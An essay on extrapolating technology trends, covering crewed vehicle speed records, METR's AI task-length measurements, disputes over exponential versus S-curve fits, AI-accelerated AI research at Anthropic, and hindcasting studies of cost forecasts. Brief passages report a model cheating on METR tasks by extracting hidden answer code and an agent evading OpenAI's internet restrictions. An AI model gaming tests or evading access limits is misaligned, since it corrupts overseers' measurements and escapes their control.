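The overlapping S-curves add up to one rising curve for the fastest crewed vehicle of any kind.

| Year | Vehicle | Speed (km/h) | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1829 | Rocket (steam locomotive) | 48 | – |
| 1903 | German electric railcar | 210 | 35 years |
| 1934 | Italian piston seaplane | 709 | 18 years |
| 1947 | Bell X-1 (rocket plane) | 1,434 | 13 years |
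| 1961 | Vostok 1 (first crewed orbit) | about 28,000 | 3 years |
| 1969 | Apollo 10 | 39,897 | 16 years |
| 2026 | Apollo 10 | 39,897 | no growth |

Until 1961 the doubling time kept shrinking, so growth was faster than exponential. In 1953 staff at the US Air Force's Office of Scientific Research drew a chart of this kind to persuade the service that spaceflight was coming. The rocket engineer and science fiction writer G. Harry Stine described the chart in an essay that *PREDICTION*, a post on an internet mailing list, dates to May 1961. In an abridged version of the essay, *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, Stine (1961) says the chart led Air Force officers to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the Earth for good, soon afterwards. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, and a Soviet probe escaped the Earth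 in January 1959.

Stine's account of these forecasts seems to be the only one. He worked closely with a former head of the office, but he wrote after Sputnik, so the forecasts may have been less exact than he remembered.

Expert opinion on spaceflight was too cautious. According to the introduction to Stine's essay, Look magazine pooled scientists' views at the start of 1958 and expected the first person in orbit between 1970 and 1980 and a trip to the Moon in the 1990s. Stine had guessed 1967 for the first person in orbit. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969.

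Stine also extended the curve much further. On a logarithmic scale, where an exponential is a straight line, his curve still bent upwards. It was close to a hyperbola and became infinite in 1982. He concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds" by that year, and worried that this was too conservative. From other curves he inferred that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun generates, and that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. The average person in 1981 actually used about two kilowatts, while the Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts.

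In *STINE*, a mailing-list post with an extract from his book on the technological singularity, Broderick (1997) objects that such curves link four or five quite different histories. He points out that athletes also keep breaking records, but no runner will ever cover a mile in a tenth of a second. When Stine published a sequel in 1986, he left out his most extreme predictions.

### When would the curve reach the speed of light?

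A more cautious forecaster in 1969 could have fitted a plain exponential. Speed had risen 831-fold since 1829, which is 9.7 doublings in 140 years, or one every 14.4 years. Light travels at 1.08 billion km/h, about 27,000 times as fast as Apollo 10, so the curve would reach the speed of light after another 14.7 doublings, or 212 years, in 2181.

The date depends on the starting point. It is 2097 if the curve starts from the railcar of 1903, 2058 if it starts from the seaplane of 1934, and in the 2030s if it starts from the rocket plane of 1947. Even the slowest of these curves is already wrong, because it implies a record of 616,000 km/h in 2026, fifteen times the actual one.

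Relativity also rules out endless exponential growth in speed, because a vehicle needs ever more energy as it approaches the speed of light and can never reach it. The astrophysicist René Heller therefore assumes that a probe's kinetic energy, rather than its speed, grows exponentially. At low speeds the two assumptions are equivalent, since doubling the speed quadruples the energy. Near the speed of light, energy can keep doubling while speed levels off, so the same progress looks exponential when measured by energy and like an S-curve when measured by speed.

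Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, estimated that vehicle speed had doubled every 15 years. At that rate, vehicles would reach a fifth of the speed of light in 2191, though he did not claim that the growth would continue. He started with a locomotive of 1804 that travelled at 4 km/h, slower than a brisk walk. Starting with a horse instead would lengthen the doubling time to about 20 years. He ended with the space probe Voyager 1, which was leaving the solar system at 17 km/s in 2015. But Voyager had reached that speed by about 1980, after it passed Saturn, so his average includes about 35 years without growth.

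Heller needed a doubling time to work out when to launch a probe to another star, since a faster one launched later might overtake it. If speed doubles every h years, the best time to launch is when the journey takes h/ln 2 years, or 21.6 years if h is 15. At that rate, if the journey would take 100 years today, it is best to wait 33 years and arrive 55 years from now. But if speed has stopped growing, each year of waiting delays the arrival by a year.

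### Heat and fuel

Fast flight heats the air in front of an aircraft. Air that the aircraft brings to a stop reaches a temperature of about

T(1 + 0.2M²),

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. In the stratosphere, at −56 °C, this gives about 117 °C at Mach 2, 390 °C at Mach 3.2 and 1,500 °C at Mach 6. Ordinary aluminium alloys start to weaken not far above 117 °C, so engineers built the SR-71, the spy plane that holds the jet record, mostly of titanium.

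Heat also limits the engine, because the hotter the incoming air, the less heat the fuel can add before parts fail. According to Gilreath's history of ramjets (jet engines that use their own forward motion to compress the air), engineers in 1955 were designing a missile to fly at the edge of this "thermal barrier". Their research director wondered whether the ramjet had already reached the end of its development.

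Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the aircraft speed record as three or four generations of technology, the last of which reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. It also attributes the halt to a lack of economic and regulatory will, which is a better explanation than a physical limit because other aircraft have flown much faster. The X-15, a crewed rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and an uncrewed scramjet aircraft reached 10,870 km/h in 2004.

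Rockets carry their own oxygen and can leave the atmosphere, but they need enormous amounts of fuel. The speed a rocket can gain is

v = u ln R,

where u is the speed of its exhaust and R is its mass with full tanks divided by its mass with empty ones. Hydrogen and oxygen, the most efficient propellants in regular use, give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s. Gaining 11.1 km/s, Apollo 10's top speed, takes an R of about 12. Doubling the speed squares R, to about 140, and doubling it again squares R again, to about 19,000. At the 616,000 km/h that the exponential gives for 2026, R would be about 3 × 10^16.

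Apollo 10 set its speed record on the way home, when it was accelerated by Earth's gravity rather than its engines. Anything that falls to Earth from the distance of the Moon reaches about 11 km/s. A crew returning from Mars could arrive faster, but nobody has gone there.

The first crew to return from the Moon since 1972 therefore came back at almost the same speed. NASA put Artemis II's top speed in April 2026 at 39,692 km/h, about 200 km/h short of the record, according to NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* (2026). The pilot, Victor Glover, said the capsule's screens had shown Mach 38.89, or 48,021 km/h. The km/h figure appears to be a conversion error, because it equals the Mach number times the speed of sound near the ground, and sound travels about a sixth slower in the cold upper atmosphere. NASA (2026) found that the capsule entered the atmosphere within one mile per hour of the predicted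 speed, which OPB's *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown* (2026) gives as 39,668 km/h. The exact figure for Apollo 10 comes from a weak source, The Executive Brief's *Artemis II hits Mach 39*, but it is consistent with NASA's comparison.

### Too few buyers

Few customers would pay for more speed. The United States built only 32 SR-71s and retired them in the 1990s, when satellites could already do much of their reconnaissance. Concorde, which carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary airliner. Only British Airways and Air France bought it, and just 14 entered service.

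Noise reduced the market further. Supersonic aircraft make a loud boom that is heard along the ground beneath their path, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land. President Trump ordered the repeal of that ban in 2025, but the airliner that the American company Boom is developing would fly at Mach 1.7, slower than Concorde. Most passengers still travel at about 900 km/h, as they did on the first large jets of the late 1950s. Bomb yields stopped growing at about the same time, also for lack of demand.

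### Space probes and exponential trends

Uncrewed probes have gone much faster than people. NASA's Parker Solar Probe passed the Sun at about 692,000 km/h in December 2024, more than the exponential curve for crewed vehicles gives for 2026. But Parker gained most of that speed by falling towards the Sun. Its speed is also measured relative to the Sun, while Apollo 10's is measured relative to the Earth, which itself moves around the Sun at about 107,000 km/h.

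Berleant and colleagues looked for other measures of progress in space exploration that might grow exponentially. The launch mass of probes changed little or not at all over time, so they turned to how long probes keep working. The lifespan of craft sent to the Moon, planets and other bodies doubled every 7 years, but most of the improvement came before the 1990s. For missions led by NASA since 1992, the doubling time was 17 years. For satellites, their formula gives a doubling time of about 12 years, although they give 15 in the text.

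They chose lifespan because it showed a useful trend, so the trend is weak evidence about space exploration as a whole. Their method also exaggerates the growth. Because some old probes still work, they date each lifespan by the year it ended. No probe that failed in 1965 could have lasted twenty years, since nobody had launched one by 1945. Average lifespans would therefore have risen for a while even if engineers had learned nothing. The trend also cannot continue for long. If it did, by about 2038 a typical probe reaching the end of its life would have been launched before the first successful Moon probe, which was launched in 1959.

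Berleant and colleagues also tried Wright's law, under which a product improves by a fixed percentage each time the total number made doubles. It fitted the probes about as well as an exponential did. If people stop building, improvement stops under Wright's law but continues under an exponential. The aircraft record is closer to Wright's law in this respect, since nobody has built a successor to the SR-71.

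### The missing successor

Stine made the same argument as Kurzweil forty years earlier. He noticed that the speed of each kind of vehicle levelled off and that a new kind then raised the record. He admitted that he had no idea how people could travel at near-infinite speed, but inferred from the curve that a major breakthrough must come within twenty years. He based this on about as many past transitions as Kurzweil has for computing.

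The nuclear rocket was a candidate to succeed the chemical rocket. American engineers ran nuclear rocket engines on test stands in the 1960s. These engines heat hydrogen in a reactor and expel it at about 8 km/s, nearly twice the exhaust speed of the best chemical engines. The government cancelled the programme in 1973, when it had no plans to send people to Mars and so no use for the engines. Chipmakers, by contrast, have so far had buyers waiting for each new generation of chips.

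A forecaster in 1969 who relied on Kurzweil's law to predict vehicle speed would have been wrong for the next 57 years, even though computing kept improving. Kurzweil could reply that his law is about technology as a whole, and that people now meet by video instead of flying faster, but in that case the law cannot be used to predict any particular capability.

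## The length of tasks that AI can complete

No technology has yet replaced the rocket, but the best-known measure of AI progress is still rising, and has risen faster since 2024. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. People now widely share its chart as evidence that AI improves exponentially.

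### From human working times to a trend

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

1. Skilled professionals do each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.
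3. METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date of each leading model and fits a straight line.

The suite has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score all of them. The professionals average about five years of relevant experience. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times.

The curve in the second step is

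p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the time horizon and β the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, p is ½. The length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time is h/4^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a β of about 0.6, which makes the curve shallow. On tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, the model would still succeed about 40 per cent of the time.

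A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them, and an AI usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. A single horizon also hides large differences in how often an AI succeeds at tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

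### From half a minute to sixteen hours

The table uses the rounded values in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and adds METR's later result for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
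| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Unknown |

The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. For models released between 2019 and 2025, it is roughly 200 days, which multiplies the horizon by three or four each year. For models released since 2024, it is 89 days, which multiplies the horizon by 17 each year. The 89-day figure comes from January 2026, when METR switched to a larger suite of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on that suite, so the recent trend relies on few points. In March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

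The choice of rate makes a large difference within a single year. Starting from Opus 4.5's five hours, the horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 18 hours at the old rate and over 100 at the new one. In January, Cotra chose 24 hours as her median forecast (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, after METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

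But the estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. METR can measure a model accurately only if the suite contains enough tasks that the model usually fails, and few tasks are hard enough for the newest models. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

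Cheating makes measurement harder still. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR could not give a robust time horizon because the result depended so heavily on how it treated cheating attempts.

METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the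 designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Clean tasks and messy work

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that it timed a very small, biased sample of people. METR agrees that its tasks are more self-contained and have clearer goals than most paid work. AI does worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. If such problems made every time horizon too long by the same factor, the doubling time would still be correct. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differ in length.

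Data from inside AI companies suggest that the growth rate may differ too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own research work. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months of growth at one doubling every four months. Naam finds that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the chart would predict. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's own experts may do the same work up to ten times faster, but this doesn't explain why the gap widened. The OpenAI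 series covers less than a year, so the slower growth may not last.

### An S-curve through the same points

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data do not support exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. The curve's midpoint, or inflection, falls on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that an S-curve would put it far in the future.

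The two teams measure errors differently. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an estimate of half the true value counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimise squared errors in the horizon itself. GPT-4's horizon was only about four minutes, so almost any low value fits the early models, and the few models of 2025 determine the shape of the curve. Ge and colleagues' S-curve typically misses by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18, but they acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because METR did not choose its curve to minimise that kind of error.

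They also propose a second model, which separates base ability from reasoning:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r).

Here b is the ability a model gets from its size and training data, r is what it gains from training to reason step by step, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r follow S-curves, and r applies only to reasoning models, the first of which was o1-preview in September 2024. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own in June 2026. Growth then continues only if another breakthrough adds a new factor.

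Ge and colleagues prove that a product of k S-curves can look exponential for a long time before it levels off. While all the factors are far below their ceilings, each grows exponentially and the product grows at k times their rate. The growth rate falls as one factor after another levels off. But in METR's data the growth rate has risen since 2024, which the arrival of a new factor, such as reasoning, can explain and a fixed set of such factors cannot. The dispute is therefore about whether new methods will keep arriving. Kurzweil's law failed for vehicle speed because they stopped.

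Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that the next model did not fit the curve. The data support him. METR gave o3, from April 2025, a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and Grok 4, from July, 1 hour 50 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). A curve with its midpoint between them, in June, has a ceiling of twice its value at that point, which is between three and four hours. Opus 4.5 exceeded that with 4 hours 49 minutes. METR published this figure in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but Ge and colleagues did not include it. Opus 4.6 followed in February with 12 hours. METR measured it on the larger suite, which gives somewhat longer horizons, but even the lower end of its interval, adjusted for this, is above the ceiling.

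The second model is harder to refute. Its forecasts until July 2026 are nearly the same as those of METR's original exponential, and both were too low for Opus 4.6. The exponential would have reached about six hours by mid-2026, and the reasoning factor could at most double after its inflection, so a rough estimate of the second model's ceiling is about 12 hours. Mythos Preview had already exceeded that, but the estimate would be too low if base ability still had far to rise.

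Ge and colleagues write that their goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are. In his reply, Alexander refutes their curve but doesn't show that the exponential will continue, and his rule for how long trends last assumes that nobody understands the cause. METR rejects S-curves because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings, and this dispute supports that reason.

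A better test is to fit each curve to part of the data and see how well it predicts the rest. Epoch AI did this for four measures of AI progress in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

### Capability has no natural unit

Gregory Lewis raised a different objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026). Lewis argues that nobody can say whether AI capability grows exponentially without a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement. Temperature has such a scale, since the step from 10 to 11 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 21. Test scores usually lack one. For example, someone who answers six questions out of ten is not 50 per cent better at mathematics than someone who answers four.

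The Epoch Capabilities Index shows how much the scale matters. It combines about 50 tests into a single number for each model, somewhat like an IQ score, and has risen almost in a straight line while time horizons have risen exponentially. The index assumes that a model's score on a test is

σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the test, α how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). METR's success curve has the same form, with log h in place of C and log t in place of D. A straight line in C and an exponential in h are therefore much the same picture on different axes. According to Naam, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

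Neither axis is obviously the right one. Equal steps on the index depend on the function σ, and other functions fit the scores about as well. Time horizons have real units, but Lewis suggests that they grow exponentially because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder. Steady improvement in AI would then produce exponentially longer horizons. Equating hours with capability also has odd results. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, and that gain of 426 minutes would make a single new version a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

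That comparison is less strange than it sounds, because any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than in its whole previous history. This isn't a problem for transistor counts, which are meant only to count transistors. Hours are also a useful unit for predicting when AI could complete a month-long software project. Lewis's objection applies to using hours as a measure of capability in general.

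The choice of scale also changes the feedback exponent. If h grows exponentially, dh/dt = ch and φ is 1. If we count doublings of h instead, the same progress is linear and φ is 0, as if existing AI did nothing to speed up the next improvement. So we cannot tell how strong the feedback is from the shape of the curve alone.

Even the acceleration since 2024 may partly come from the tests. Scores on METR's suite started rising faster once they reached about 25 per cent, roughly when models had mastered the short tasks and moved on to the longer ones. Longer tasks have more steps. If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it completes a 20-step task 12 per cent of the time, but at 95 per cent per step it completes the task 36 per cent of the time. Steady progress on single steps would therefore look like a sudden acceleration once the tests became longer. At about the same time,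 the Epoch index gained many new tests of mathematics and coding, which on average separate models about one and a half times as sharply as the older ones. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, but if he is right, the acceleration in one measure does not confirm the acceleration in the other.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Direct evidence of feedback has to come from the companies that build AI. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. This is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. His estimate depends on how much research benefits from extra code. If research output grew with the cube root of the amount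 of code, for example, eight times as much code would double research output.

Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is different from the speed of the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a small survey with poorly framed questions.

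Anthropic has set a threshold that is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) In September, Cunningham and colleagues judged that AI's feedback into AI research was "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration.

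METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the speed-up at about two, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean that progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

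METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

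Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises several weaknesses that METR itself names. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later period look faster. Lewis's objection applies here too, because "twice as fast" has a precise meaning only if every point on the index represents the same amount of progress.

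A twofold speed-up does not contradict Cunningham and colleagues. Suppose each year's worth of progress takes 50 per cent more research effort than the last. If better AI makes researchers 30 per cent more productive over the same period, progress slows down unless companies add people or computers. If it makes them 70 per cent more productive, progress speeds up without those additions. METR estimated how much AI helps now, but self-sustaining acceleration requires that help to grow faster than the difficulty of research. Anthropic's scores so far show roughly a single change from one steady rate to another, which could come from the one-time adoption of useful tools. METR thinks AI's contribution has been growing, and it saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion.

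So far, AI has helped mostly by assisting human researchers. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's test of what AI can do alone on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimates that each further 1 per cent gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 gained nothing, GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. By METR's estimate, $10,000 of human work would have gained about 4 per cent. The models started from a highly optimised program, and newer models may do better, but the results give little sign that AI could have sustained the pace of research without people.

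### Money, computing power and pauses

Companies have also increased their spending on AI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. As with chips, higher revenue funds further progress, here by paying for more computing power. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic. It thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted.

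Spending cannot keep growing this fast for long. If the industry earned $100 billion a year and revenue grew eightfold every year, revenue would exceed the world economy's annual output, roughly $120 trillion, in about three and a half years. If progress depends on exponentially growing inputs, it will slow when growth in those inputs slows.

Growth in task length could slow sooner. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* links the fast growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success. When this training used only a small share of computing power, companies could expand it much faster than their total computing power. The post forecasts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share. METR's November results do not show such a slowdown on tasks that a computer can check.

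Companies can also slow down by choice. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent evaded its internet restrictions. If horizons double every four months, two weeks without progress makes the horizon on any later date about 8 per cent shorter than it would have been, which is far too little to notice in METR's data. A four-month halt would make it half as long. On the chart, a long pause could look like the start of an S-curve even if progress later resumed at the old rate.

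The public trend can also bend because METR's chart includes only released models. Anthropic's recent scores include three stronger models that it has so far not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the public models alone could fit steady progress with a single jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. If companies keep more of their best models private, the public chart could flatten while progress continues inside the companies.

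## How well extrapolated curves have predicted

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AI task length for 2030, but researchers can test how well extrapolation would have worked in the past. They use hindcasting, which means fitting a curve to the early part of a record and seeing how well it predicts the rest, as Epoch AI did in its test of AI progress.

### Six formulas and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for predicting the cost of a technology. It tested them by hindcasting, which means using earlier data to predict later costs that are already known. The data covered 62 technologies, including transistors and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. One formula was a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in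 which the cost falls as the total number ever made rises. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying aircraft production.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. More complicated formulas did no better. One that combined the two laws fitted past data well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. An extra parameter helps a curve fit chance variations in past data, which do not recur.

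Forecast errors grew faster than the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The 11-year forecast was therefore uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and the 21-year forecast by a factor of about five. These ranges show the typical error, so the true cost should quite often fall outside them.

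No single method of extrapolation has won general acceptance. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed trend extrapolation and found only 25 studies from 1990 to 2022 that met its criteria. It concluded that the best method depends on the data, the field and the user's needs.

### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how uncertain an extrapolation should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which changes each year by a constant μ (the drift) plus a random shock of typical size s. Each shock shifts the expected cost in all later years, whereas with an ordinary fitted trend line, the cost is expected to return to the line.

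A forecaster who has observed m yearly changes estimates the drift as their average and extends it τ years ahead. The variance of the error in the logarithm of cost is then

s²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks, which add s² to the variance every year. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. That estimate is an average of m changes, so its variance is s²/m, and forecasting τ years ahead multiplies its error by τ. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so a forecast that looks as far ahead as the data go back has twice the variance it would have if the true drift were known.

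Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to cluster, so shocks cancel out less than they would if they were independent. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this and chose its strength to match the observed errors.

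Their main example is the price of solar modules, which was 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. They had 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a typical shock of 0.15. For 2030, τ is 17, and the calculation goes as follows:

- The central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or 15 cents.
- The simple formula gives a variance of 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or 0.58. Its square root is 0.76, so a 95 per cent band runs from about 3 to 67 cents.
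- The correction raises 0.76 to 1.03 and widens the band to between 2 cents and $1.13.

The chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 5 per cent with the correction and 1 per cent without it.

The forecast has done reasonably well so far. For 2024 the same method gives a central price of 27 cents a watt and a band from 6 cents to $1.24. Chinese factories sold modules that year for about 10 cents a watt, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 dollars. That is less than a third of the central forecast but still inside the band. Without the correction, the band would have narrowly missed it. The gap overstates the central forecast's error a little, because there was a glut in 2024 and many factories sold at a loss.

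Technologies that improve quickly are harder to predict. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the typical shock rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. Their figures imply that the 95 per cent band for a ten-year forecast of transistor prices extends by a factor of about five in either direction. For DNA sequencing, the factor is about a thousand. Even at the top of that band, the cost of sequencing would fall fourfold in ten years, so a fall in cost is much more certain than its size.

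### Does time or production drive the cost down?

Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast whenever production grows exponentially. Cumulative production of solar modules grew by about 37 per cent a year, which doubled it every 2.2 years, and the price fell by about 23 per cent with each doubling. That is equivalent to a fall of about 11 per cent a year, so both laws fit the price data.

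Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared the two laws on 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though they gave it the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Cumulative production rises very smoothly, because a single bad year hardly changes a total that includes all earlier years. It therefore tracks time closely, and the data can barely distinguish the two laws.

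The difference would matter if production stopped growing. If factories made solar modules at a constant yearly rate for ten years, Moore's law would still predict a price fall of about 70 per cent, but Wright's law would predict only 39 per cent. The databases rarely show production falling, so these studies provide little evidence on which forecast would be right.

Even a perfect fit to Wright's law would not show that production causes the improvement. Lafond and colleagues point out that lower prices can also raise production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. They also cite research that found steady improvement in technologies whose production or patenting was not growing exponentially. The cause matters to governments that subsidise a new technology to make it cheaper. Their subsidies lower costs if production drives the improvement, but mostly pay for buying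 the technology early if costs fall with time anyway.

### Which technologies the tests include

The databases contain mostly technologies that kept improving. Nagy and colleagues used whatever series they could find with at least ten consecutive years of data, so a technology that failed after five years would not qualify. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their data come from published studies of cost reduction and are not a representative sample.

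Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including crude oil, gasoline, sugar and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They decided which to drop using each complete series, including the years they then "forecast". Someone making a real forecast in 1970 could not have known which technologies to drop. Their results therefore show only how well a trend predicts the cost of a technology that turns out to keep improving.

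About three-quarters of the 53 remaining technologies are chemicals and metals. Many of their data series come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis, which raised the cost of making chemicals from oil. A test that continued through the 1970s would probably have found larger errors.

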